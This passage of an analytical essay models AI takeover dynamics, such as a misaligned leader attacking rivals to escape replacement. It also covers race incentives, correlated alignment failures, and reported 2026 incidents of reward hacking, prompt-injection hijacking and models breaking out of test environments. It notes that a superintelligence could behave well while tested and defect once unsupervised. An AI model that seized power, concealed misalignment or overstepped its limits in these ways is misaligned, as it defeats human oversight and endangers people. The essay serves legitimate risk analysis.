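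The lead on another index changed hands even faster that autumn. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, one ahead of Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon then took the lead with 59 (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting; one setting down, the top models tie at 62 (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

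Public scores can't show who has the best unreleased model, and a lead in unreleased models would matter most in an intelligence explosion. A company whose systems had begun to improve themselves quickly might prefer to use them for research than to sell them.

The gap between countries is wider. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. A seven-month lead would make American models about 3.5 times as capable if capability doubled every 17 weeks, and more than 30,000 times as capable if it doubled every two weeks. So even if several American companies survived, there might be no Chinese project able to resist them.

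### Attack, lag and defence

A ratio doesn't tell you who gets to act first. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein address this with their Lag-Attack-Defense model, which treats the contest as a matter of four durations:

- Takeoff time is how long a new AI needs before it is free to pursue its goals and able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is how much later the follower's takeoff begins than the leader's.
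- Attack time is how long the leader needs, after takeoff, to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers any undefended rival.
- Defence time is how long the follower needs, after its own takeoff, to put up a defence, which then always holds.

The leader's attack can come after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower's defence is ready after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears in both sums and drops out, so the outcome is unipolar when

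attack time < lag time + defence time.

When a follower is seven weeks behind the leader and needs one week to defend itself, the leader wins if it can attack in less than eight weeks. Because the follower starts later, it loses even if it can defend itself as fast as the leader can attack.

Often it is enough to know which duration is longest. If lag time exceeds attack time, the attack comes before the follower has finished its takeoff. If defence time exceeds attack time, the follower loses even with no lag at all. The exact lengths matter only when attack time is the longest of the three. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects a lag of months, attacks and defences that take days, and a defence time of about half the attack time. The probabilities might be:

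| Order, longest first | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Unipolar |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Unipolar |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the lengths |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the lengths |

The unipolar rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound because some of the remaining 0.08 may also be unipolar. If an attack takes ten days and a defence takes three, the follower survives if it is six days behind but not if it is eight days behind.

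Assuming probability distributions for the durations gives a single probability instead of a bound. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's cases, lag, attack and defence are all normally distributed, with means of 15, 30 and 3 days (they leave the unit open) and standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. A unipolar outcome requires lag plus defence minus attack to be above zero. This difference averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, and if the three durations are independent, its standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 4.4 days. Zero is therefore about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is about 0.003.

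The model is very sensitive to its inputs. If the average lag is 27 days instead of 15, the probability of a unipolar outcome rises from 0.003 to 0.5, and at 39 days it is 0.997. Nobody knows how long a superintelligence would need to disable its rivals, let alone to within three days. If the standard deviation of attack time is 20 days and the other inputs stay as in the example, the probability rises from 0.003 to 0.28. The figures of 0.92 and 0.003 follow from particular beliefs about the durations and are not estimates of what will happen.

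### What changes when the assumptions change

Takeoff time cancels out only because the model assumes it is equal for both projects. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that an alignment tax could break this assumption. For example, the leader's takeoff might last 60 days because its developers test thoroughly, while the follower's lasts 30 because its developers don't. If the follower starts 20 days after the leader, it finishes on day 50, ten days before the leader.

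Bostrom argues that the shape of the takeoff also matters, in a passage that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote. In his example, a project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence and is six months ahead of the next project. The leader takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point after which the system itself drives most of its improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. The follower reaches the crossover three months after that. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

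In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the shape makes no difference, because a finished defence holds against an attacker of any strength. That is hard to believe when the attacker is 128 times as capable as the defender. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the outcome may depend on relative capability, and they suggest borrowing from the economics of conflict, where each side's probability of winning depends on its resources. In the simplest version, a side's odds of winning equal the ratio of its capability to its opponent's. A leader seven weeks ahead would then win 57 per cent of the time if capability doubles every 17 weeks, 92 per cent if it doubles every two weeks, and 99 per cent if it doubles every week.

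The basic model also assumes that the leader attacks. In a later version, the leader attacks only if attacking has a higher expected value than coexisting. If victory is worth 100 to the leader, coexistence 60 and a failed attack 50, attacking is worthwhile when its chance of success is above (60 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 20 per cent. If the rivals can respond to a failed attack by destroying the leader, failure is worth 0 and the required chance rises to 60 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a power-seeking leader to attack in nearly all cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

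Two complications favour restraint. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has to allow for an attack from a more advanced rival, which makes defence more attractive. And a system that wants to rule alone has to beat every rival. If it has a 90 per cent chance against each of five rivals and the contests are independent, it beats all five only 59 per cent of the time, and it has to divide its effort among them.

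Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave out bargaining because, they argue, the leader couldn't be trusted to keep a deal. Even if the follower makes concessions, the leader can still gain by attacking later, when it may be stronger. Consensus-1, the jointly designed enforcer in the *AI 2027* stories, is an answer to this problem, but in one story it takes most of a year to build, and a leader that can attack in eight weeks has little reason to wait that long.

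### An aligned leader and a misaligned one

The model applies to AIs that seek power and act on their own. If the leading AI is aligned, its principals may not want to attack anyone, because an attack could break the law or start a war and they can't be sure that their system is aligned. They might use the lead for more testing instead. A misaligned AI in the lead has an incentive to attack soon, since its developers may discover that it is misaligned and replace it.

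In the invented example at the start, project A has an 80 per cent chance of producing an aligned system and project B has a 50 per cent chance. Suppose that whichever comes first could eliminate the other, and that a misaligned leader would always do so and an aligned one half the time.

| Outcome | A arrives first | B arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system rules alone | 20% | 50% |
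| An aligned system rules alone | 40% | 25% |
| Both survive, both aligned | 20% | 20% |
| Both survive, leader aligned and follower misaligned | 20% | 5% |

The order of arrival changes the chance of misaligned rule from 20 to 50 per cent, even though neither project's safety work has changed. Restraint by aligned leaders also raises the share of unipolar outcomes that are misaligned. When A comes first, its system is misaligned only a fifth of the time, but a third of the unipolar outcomes are misaligned, because aligned leaders pass up half of their chances to take over. If the only worry is a misaligned sole ruler, the worst case is a careless project with a long lead, so other projects do some good just by staying close behind it.

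Good security also has mixed effects. It makes it harder for a misaligned AI to break into a developer's computers or escape from them, but it would protect a misaligned follower from an aligned leader that wanted to stop it.

### What rivals can do about a leader

A leader that could beat any single rival may still lose to several of them acting together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025, with the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, as the unit.

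| Developer | Median estimate (million H100s) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

By these medians, the other four had 2.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI. A crude measure of each side's strength is its computing power multiplied by the capability of its AI. By that measure, a leader with OpenAI's share would need AI 2.5 times as capable as its rivals' to match all four together. A seven-week lead would provide this only if capability doubled about every five weeks or faster. The rivals would still have only those seven weeks to notice the danger and trust one another enough to combine.

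The estimates are rough because developers rarely disclose their chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) relies on indirect evidence, such as power capacity and spending, and some guesswork. The ranking may also change soon. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If their computing power grew at the same rates from the end of 2025, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in spring 2027.

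A leader could increase its research capacity quickly in other ways. About half of OpenAI's computing power went to serving customers in 2025, and the company could switch that to research. It could also try to rent more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. No real company is close to the 50 per cent share that the American government gives OpenBrain in *AI 2027*.

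But a leader that rents its computing power depends on its suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, and Anthropic's suppliers include Google, as Epoch AI notes. Google therefore owns some of the machines that Anthropic, one of its main rivals, would need to run an intelligence explosion. Google could refuse to supply more machines, or switch off the existing ones in an emergency, as long as people at Google still controlled them.

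A rival can also steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which cuts the lag to however long the theft takes. But the thief needs chips to run the model. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, so a Chinese project that stole the best American model could run far fewer copies of it. Developers who publish their models' weights limit the leader's advantage without any theft. Their models have trailed the best closed models by about four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

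The most drastic option is sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state can safely let another build superintelligence first. If the builder loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if the builder keeps control, its rivals' survival depends on its goodwill. They therefore expect states to threaten, and if necessary carry out, attacks on any project that seeks dominance, which could range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend clear warnings about what would trigger an attack, data centres far from cities and enough openness for rivals to see what happens inside them.

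This adds a possibility that the Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves out, which is that governments can act before any AI has finished its takeoff. It also gives a laggard a way to make up for a long lag, provided it notices in time. Satellites can spot a large data centre but not a better algorithm. If capability doubles every week, a government that takes four weeks to detect an intelligence explosion and decide what to do will face a system 16 times as capable as it was at the start. Leaders may also lose their nerve. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

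Sabotage is an option for states, but not for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Between American companies, the obstacles to a sole winner are short leads, the cloud companies and the US government. Deterrence matters most between the United States and China, where the lead is long enough to be decisive even if AI improves much more slowly. It works against careful and careless projects alike, because Beijing would still see an aligned American superintelligence as a threat. An attack that stops a careful leader passes the lead to the next project, which may have taken fewer precautions.

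## Would different safety practices give a mix of aligned and misaligned systems?

If several superintelligences survive, the outcome depends on how many of them are aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the philosophers behind the Lag-Attack-Defense model, imagine that one new system in ten turns out to be aligned. They ask whether humanity would be safer with a single superintelligence that has defeated all the others, or with a large population of superintelligences, a tenth of them aligned.

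They prefer the population, because a single system gives humanity a 10 per cent chance of an aligned ruler and nothing to fall back on. Millidge (2026) similarly argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that a single dominant AI would have to be perfectly aligned at the first attempt. In the population, a tenth of the systems would be aligned, and a critical mass of aligned systems might be enough for people to survive. Even if the aligned systems were too weak for that on their own, people could still have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

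Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this judgement tentative, mainly because several superintelligences might fight long wars that nobody wins. People could die as bystanders even if many of the systems were aligned. If such wars are likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single system could be safer. They also accept that more projects make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AI at all, or to find and disable it in time.

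If persistent conflict would kill everyone, and without it the aligned tenth would protect humanity half the time, the population is safer than a single system unless the chance of persistent conflict exceeds 80 per cent. But if 60 per cent of systems are aligned and they always protect humanity in peacetime, a 40 per cent chance of conflict is enough to make a single system as safe as the population. The case for many systems is therefore strongest when alignment is unlikely, because a single system would then probably be misaligned.

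The thought experiment also relies on the law of large numbers. In a large population of independent systems, the aligned fraction will be close to one in ten. But only a handful of projects are at the frontier. With five independent projects, the chance that none produces an aligned system is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and it takes 29 projects to bring it below 5 per cent. Running a million copies of one model doesn't lower that chance, because they all have the same goals.

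### Five projects instead of a population

Take five equal projects, each with a 30 per cent chance of producing an aligned system. If their fates are independent, the chance of at least one aligned system is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, and the chance of at least one misaligned system is 1 − 0.3⁵ = 0.998. Adding up the chances of exactly three, four and five successes gives the chance that most are aligned:

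10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.16.

At the other extreme, all five projects succeed or fail together, perhaps because they use the same method. There is then a 30 per cent chance that all five systems are aligned and a 70 per cent chance that none is. The table compares the two extremes for projects that each have a 30 per cent chance of success, and for projects that each have a 70 per cent chance.

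| | 30% each, independent | 30% each, shared fate | 70% each, independent | 70% each, shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned | 83% | 30% | 99.8% | 70% |
| At least one misaligned | 99.8% | 70% | 83% | 30% |
| Most aligned | 16% | 30% | 84% | 70% |
| Average number aligned | 1.5 of 5 | 1.5 of 5 | 3.5 of 5 | 3.5 of 5 |

Correlation doesn't change the average number of aligned systems. What independence does is make results near the average more common and extreme results rarer. At 30 per cent each, the average of 1.5 falls short of a majority, so an aligned majority needs unusual luck, and independence makes that luck rarer. At 70 per cent each, the average of 3.5 is already a majority, and independence makes it more secure. (At exactly 50 per cent, the chance of a majority is 50 per cent either way.)

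Whether variety among projects is good therefore depends on how many of the systems need to be aligned. If one aligned superintelligence could defend everyone, variety helps whatever each project's odds of success. If most systems have to be aligned, variety helps only when each project is more likely than not to succeed. If a single misaligned system could ruin everything, variety always hurts, since five independent projects that each have a 30 per cent chance of success have only a 0.2 per cent chance of all succeeding.

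Real projects would fall somewhere between the two extremes. Even if they copied nothing from one another, their outcomes would be correlated from our point of view, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose it is equally likely to be fairly easy, giving each project a 55 per cent chance of producing an aligned system, or hard, giving each a 5 per cent chance. Each project's overall chance is still 30 per cent, and the correlation between any two is only 0.3. But compared with independence, the chance of at least one aligned system drops from 83 to 60 per cent, and the chance of an aligned majority rises from 16 to 30 per cent, the same as with a shared fate.

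### What the projects have in common

Frontier developers train their models in broadly the same way. They train them first on large parts of the public internet, then on people's ratings of answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The essay *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* draws on more than 3,000 cases of reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. It argues that reinforcement learning has taught models that finishing a task earns more reward than respecting a safeguard and leaving the task undone. If so, every developer that trains this way risks the same flaw.

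Costs also make projects more alike. Training a frontier model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use a copy of someone else's. Those that build their own have good reason to repeat what worked for the leader, because a failed training run is expensive. Researchers change employers and take what they know with them. A project that steals a model gets all of it, including its flaws, as DeepCent does in the AI Futures Project's scenarios.

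Once AI systems help to build their successors, flaws can also pass from one generation to the next. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, describes a harmless example from OpenAI. A reward model, an AI that scores another AI's answers during training, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with those scores learnt to mention such creatures. OpenAI then used these models' answers to train new models, and several models ended up fixated on creatures. A habit of hiding mistakes from users could spread in the same way and would be much harder to notice than mentions of goblins.

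Developers also share outside testers, so a flaw that one set of tests misses can go unnoticed at several companies. Sometimes the tests find a weakness that all the tested models share. Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports in its *Latest News* that 464 people in a competition it ran made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models with instructions hidden in material the models were reading. Every model was hijacked at least once.

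But similar methods may not produce similar goals. Developers differ in what they add late in training. If a system's goals come mainly from that stage, one developer could succeed at alignment where another fails, and a mix of aligned and misaligned systems is likely. The opposing view is that late training mostly directs an already general system towards particular tasks, and that the system's goals come from earlier stages, which are much the same for every developer. In that case, either nearly all the systems would probably be aligned or nearly all would be misaligned.

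### How alike are the models' mistakes?

The best measurements of similarity between models compare their wrong answers to exam questions, which are only distantly related to their goals. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a separate set of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices.

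Having the same developer mattered less than accuracy. Among the 71 models, pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed over 13 points more often. Better models thus make more similar mistakes even when different companies build them, which weakens the hope that competition will supply independent attempts at alignment.

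Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 firms that used language models to rank the same job applicants, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview from any of the 20 firms (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Alignment failures could be correlated in a similar way. Adding projects would then reduce the chance that they all fail, but only down to a level set by what the projects have in common.

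Correlations can also exaggerate what models share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar use of human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. But three forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would also have perfectly correlated errors, because they would all be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that how alike models seem depends on what one would expect of independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. The multiple-choice results have the same problem to a lesser degree, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone.

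Shared mistakes also weaken a possible safeguard, having one company's AI check another's. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. A checker with a very different design would be better, and collusion would probably also be harder between two unrelated systems. Misaligned systems with a common origin might cooperate against people fairly easily, although similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation, since humans are all built alike and still fight over who gets what.

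Similarity between systems can also help, because other projects can copy an alignment method that works. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that more varied systems might be harder to align with a single strategy. Similarity therefore makes it more likely that the projects all succeed or all fail.

### How far safety practices differ

The broadest independent comparison is the latest edition of the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators across six areas. The table shows each company's overall grade, with its score on a scale up to 4.3, and its grades in three of those areas.

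| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D− (0.88) | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D− (0.87) | F | D− | F |
| SpaceXAI (listed as xAI) | F (0.65) | D− | D | F |
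| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The gap between the best and worst grades is large, but the top three companies have similar grades, and their models have also led recent capability rankings. A careless project is therefore more likely to be a late one, as in the invented example of projects A, B and C. That could change quickly. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and SpaceXAI has fallen from fourth to seventh.

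These grades are for company practices, and good practices don't guarantee aligned systems. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, while only four concern existential safety, the area closest to the alignment of a superintelligence. No company scored above D+ in that area. The Future of Life Institute reports that the panel called even the constructive attempts "entirely inadequate" and questioned the main research approaches because "detection is not prevention". If aligning a superintelligence requires a method that nobody has, a C+ company and an F company could both fail. Their differences matter much more if known methods would work for a developer that took the time to apply them carefully.

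Tests of the models themselves also show wide differences. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. In 25 scenarios designed to tempt models into reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If reinforcement learning causes reward hacking, some developers have evidently learnt to suppress most of it, at least in scenarios like these.

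But the ranking changes with the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the hardest to hijack with hidden instructions, though a different Google model had one of the worst results on another test. Attackers succeeded against the two Gemini models 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3 per cent for an open model from Nvidia. The tracker's independence is also open to question. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. An OpenAI model came first on reward hacking.

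If these differences carry over to superintelligence, the five projects won't be equally likely to produce an aligned system. Say one has a 90 per cent chance, another 30 per cent and the other three 10 per cent each, so the average is still 30 per cent. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one aligned system is 95 per cent, compared with 83 per cent when every project has a 30 per cent chance. The chance of getting both aligned and misaligned systems rises by the same amount, from 83 to 95 per cent, but the chance of an aligned majority falls from 16 to 9 per cent. One very careful project among careless ones therefore makes at least one aligned system very likely, but misaligned systems would probably outnumber it.

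### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all entered outside computer systems during tests. Claude models did so three times, according to the commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 also tried to hack real targets during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It is unlikely to be a coincidence that four companies had the same kind of failure in the same year. The commentary links Anthropic's problems to its training data and the behaviour the data teaches, and other developers could easily have the same problem.

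Some of the cases have a more mundane explanation, because several of the tests involved the same contractor. If one firm sets up tests for several developers and leaves a way out of them, models from all those developers can get out, whatever their training. This is still a correlated failure, but it lies in the testing arrangements and could be repaired without changing any of the models. However, a flawed test setup can explain only how the models were able to get out, not why models from four developers did so.

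The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest instead that developers' choices can make a large difference to how often a model oversteps its limits, even if all developers face the same underlying problem. In 122 test runs, the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, and one developer's model took 17 of them. Even if only two models had been tested, equally often and equally prone to such actions, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. This calculation treats the 19 actions as independent, but a single run may have produced several, which would make the split less surprising.

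A low rate of rule-breaking isn't the same as alignment, however. If a model breaks the rules in 0.8 per cent of situations where it has an incentive to, it will break them 8,000 times in a million such situations. A superintelligence running as very many copies would need a far lower rate, or some assurance that none of its failures would be dangerous.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. A developer that tests its models often and publishes what goes wrong will have a longer record than one that does neither. Anthropic, for example, planned to bring in METR to review its incidents independently. The incidents are also weak evidence of what a model would do with real power. A model that breaks into a computer to finish its assigned task may have no ambitions beyond that task. Ignoring a limit that its developers wanted it to respect is still a bad sign, but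 wanting to control the world would be a different problem and might have different causes.

With a superintelligence, the test record could become useless. Testers caught today's models, which either didn't try to hide what they were doing or didn't hide it well enough. A misaligned superintelligence that recognised a test could behave perfectly until it was no longer supervised, and so finish 122 runs without an unsanctioned action, just as an aligned one would.

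## Does competition make each project less safe?

The calculations so far have treated each project's chance of producing an aligned system as fixed, but competition may lower it. Suppose a project working alone would succeed 80 per cent of the time. With three independent projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than 80 per cent if competition pushes each project's chance below about 42 per cent, because 1 − 0.58³ ≈ 0.8.

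Models of AI races are meant to estimate how much care competing projects would take, and nearly all of them share three assumptions. Each project divides limited resources, such as staff time and chips, between speed and safety. The first project to finish wins a prize. If the winner's system is unsafe, everyone suffers, including rivals who were careful.

### Why careful projects cut corners

A blog post, *Safety and performance with competing managers*, gives a simple example in which two companies each choose a safe or a risky approach. The safe approach earns a company 1. The risky approach earns it 3, but has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing.

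If both play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, it gets 1.5 on average and the careful one gets 0.5. If both take the risk, the chance of avoiding disaster is one in four, so each gets 0.75 on average. Whatever its rival does, a company does better on average by taking the risk (1.5 instead of 1, or 0.75 instead of 0.5). As in the prisoner's dilemma, both therefore take it and end up worse off than if both had been careful.

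*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams choose how much safety to give up. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

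Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The extra risk lowers its expected payoff by ε/n, since its own safety matters only if it wins. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

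Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

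More teams make a disaster more likely in every row. But the risk can fall when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

More surprisingly, making everyone's capability public makes things worse, because the runner-up can then work out exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal at s = Δ/e, so the runner-up has no reason to overtake if the leader's safety is at or below that level. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the highest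 safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

This result depends on the smallest advantage guaranteeing a win. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, adds luck to the race. Teams then compete less when they learn they are far apart and more when they learn they are close. Knowing every team's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when capability almost entirely determines the winner, but it is often safer when luck plays a larger part.

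Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can do harm. That assumption fits poorly with several intelligence explosions in a row. They find that the more the total risk depends on the losers, the more dangerous the race becomes. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners on safety, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' safety work.

### Would a worse catastrophe make anyone stop?

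You might expect projects to slow down if the possible harm were large enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they wouldn't. In his model, two players can each deploy a powerful AI first, at a cost I. It works with probability π and is then worth V, of which the loser gets a share S. If it fails, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

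follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term with D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. If V = 100, π = 0.5, I = 10, D = 200 and the loser gets nothing, the leader expects −60 and the follower −100. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but a player who expects the other to deploy gains 40 by deploying first. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −960 and −1,000, and the advantage of going first would still be 40. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as D grows.

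The two companies in the blog's example would both choose safety if disaster left each with −2 instead of 0. Against a careful rival, a company would then expect 0.5 from taking the risk and 1 from staying safe; against a reckless rival, it would expect −0.75 and −0.5 respectively. In this example, each reckless company adds its own chance of disaster, whereas Tan's model has one deployment and one risk, whoever goes first.

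Which model fits better depends on what the projects believe. A project that expects the first superintelligence to determine the outcome has little reason to hold back to avoid a catastrophe that its rival would risk anyway. A project that expects several superintelligences to coexist has more reason to be careful, because its own could be the one that causes a catastrophe for everyone, including the project. Tan also notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the disagreement to timing, because they study players deciding whether to start a race and he studies players already in one.

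### More companies, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models how the number of companies affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

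First, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, which raises the conditional risk (the chance of doom if somebody reaches AGI). Second, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level it expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that staying out doesn't protect a firm from a catastrophe someone else causes, so it may as well try to win.

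A toy model with invented numbers shows both effects. Firms share one unit of resources equally. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the winner's system is safe with a probability equal to the square root of what that firm spent on safety. Winning safely is worth 3, and a disaster costs every firm 1. Solving for the equilibrium gives:

| Firms | Spent on speed | Chance that the winner's system causes a disaster | Expected payoff per firm |
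|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 47% | +0.34 |
| 3 | 50% | 59% | −0.18 |
| 5 | 55% | 70% | −0.52 |

Here the critical number of firms lies between two and three. With three firms, each expects to lose 0.18, but a firm that dropped out while the others continued as before would expect to lose 0.59. The risk rises faster than the share spent on speed because each firm also has a smaller budget, and one firm's safety work doesn't help another. If firms published what they learnt about safety, splitting the pool of resources among them would do less damage.

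The third result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the conditional risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because they use some of the extra resources for safety, but raises it when there are more. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the conditional risk in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Nobody knows the critical number for real companies, so it is hard to tell whether the five large American developers are above or below it.

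*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the harm from racing. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. A slower lab learns more about safety before it reaches each dangerous level of capability, but it also stays there longer.

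| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, being early matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, being early earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
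| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

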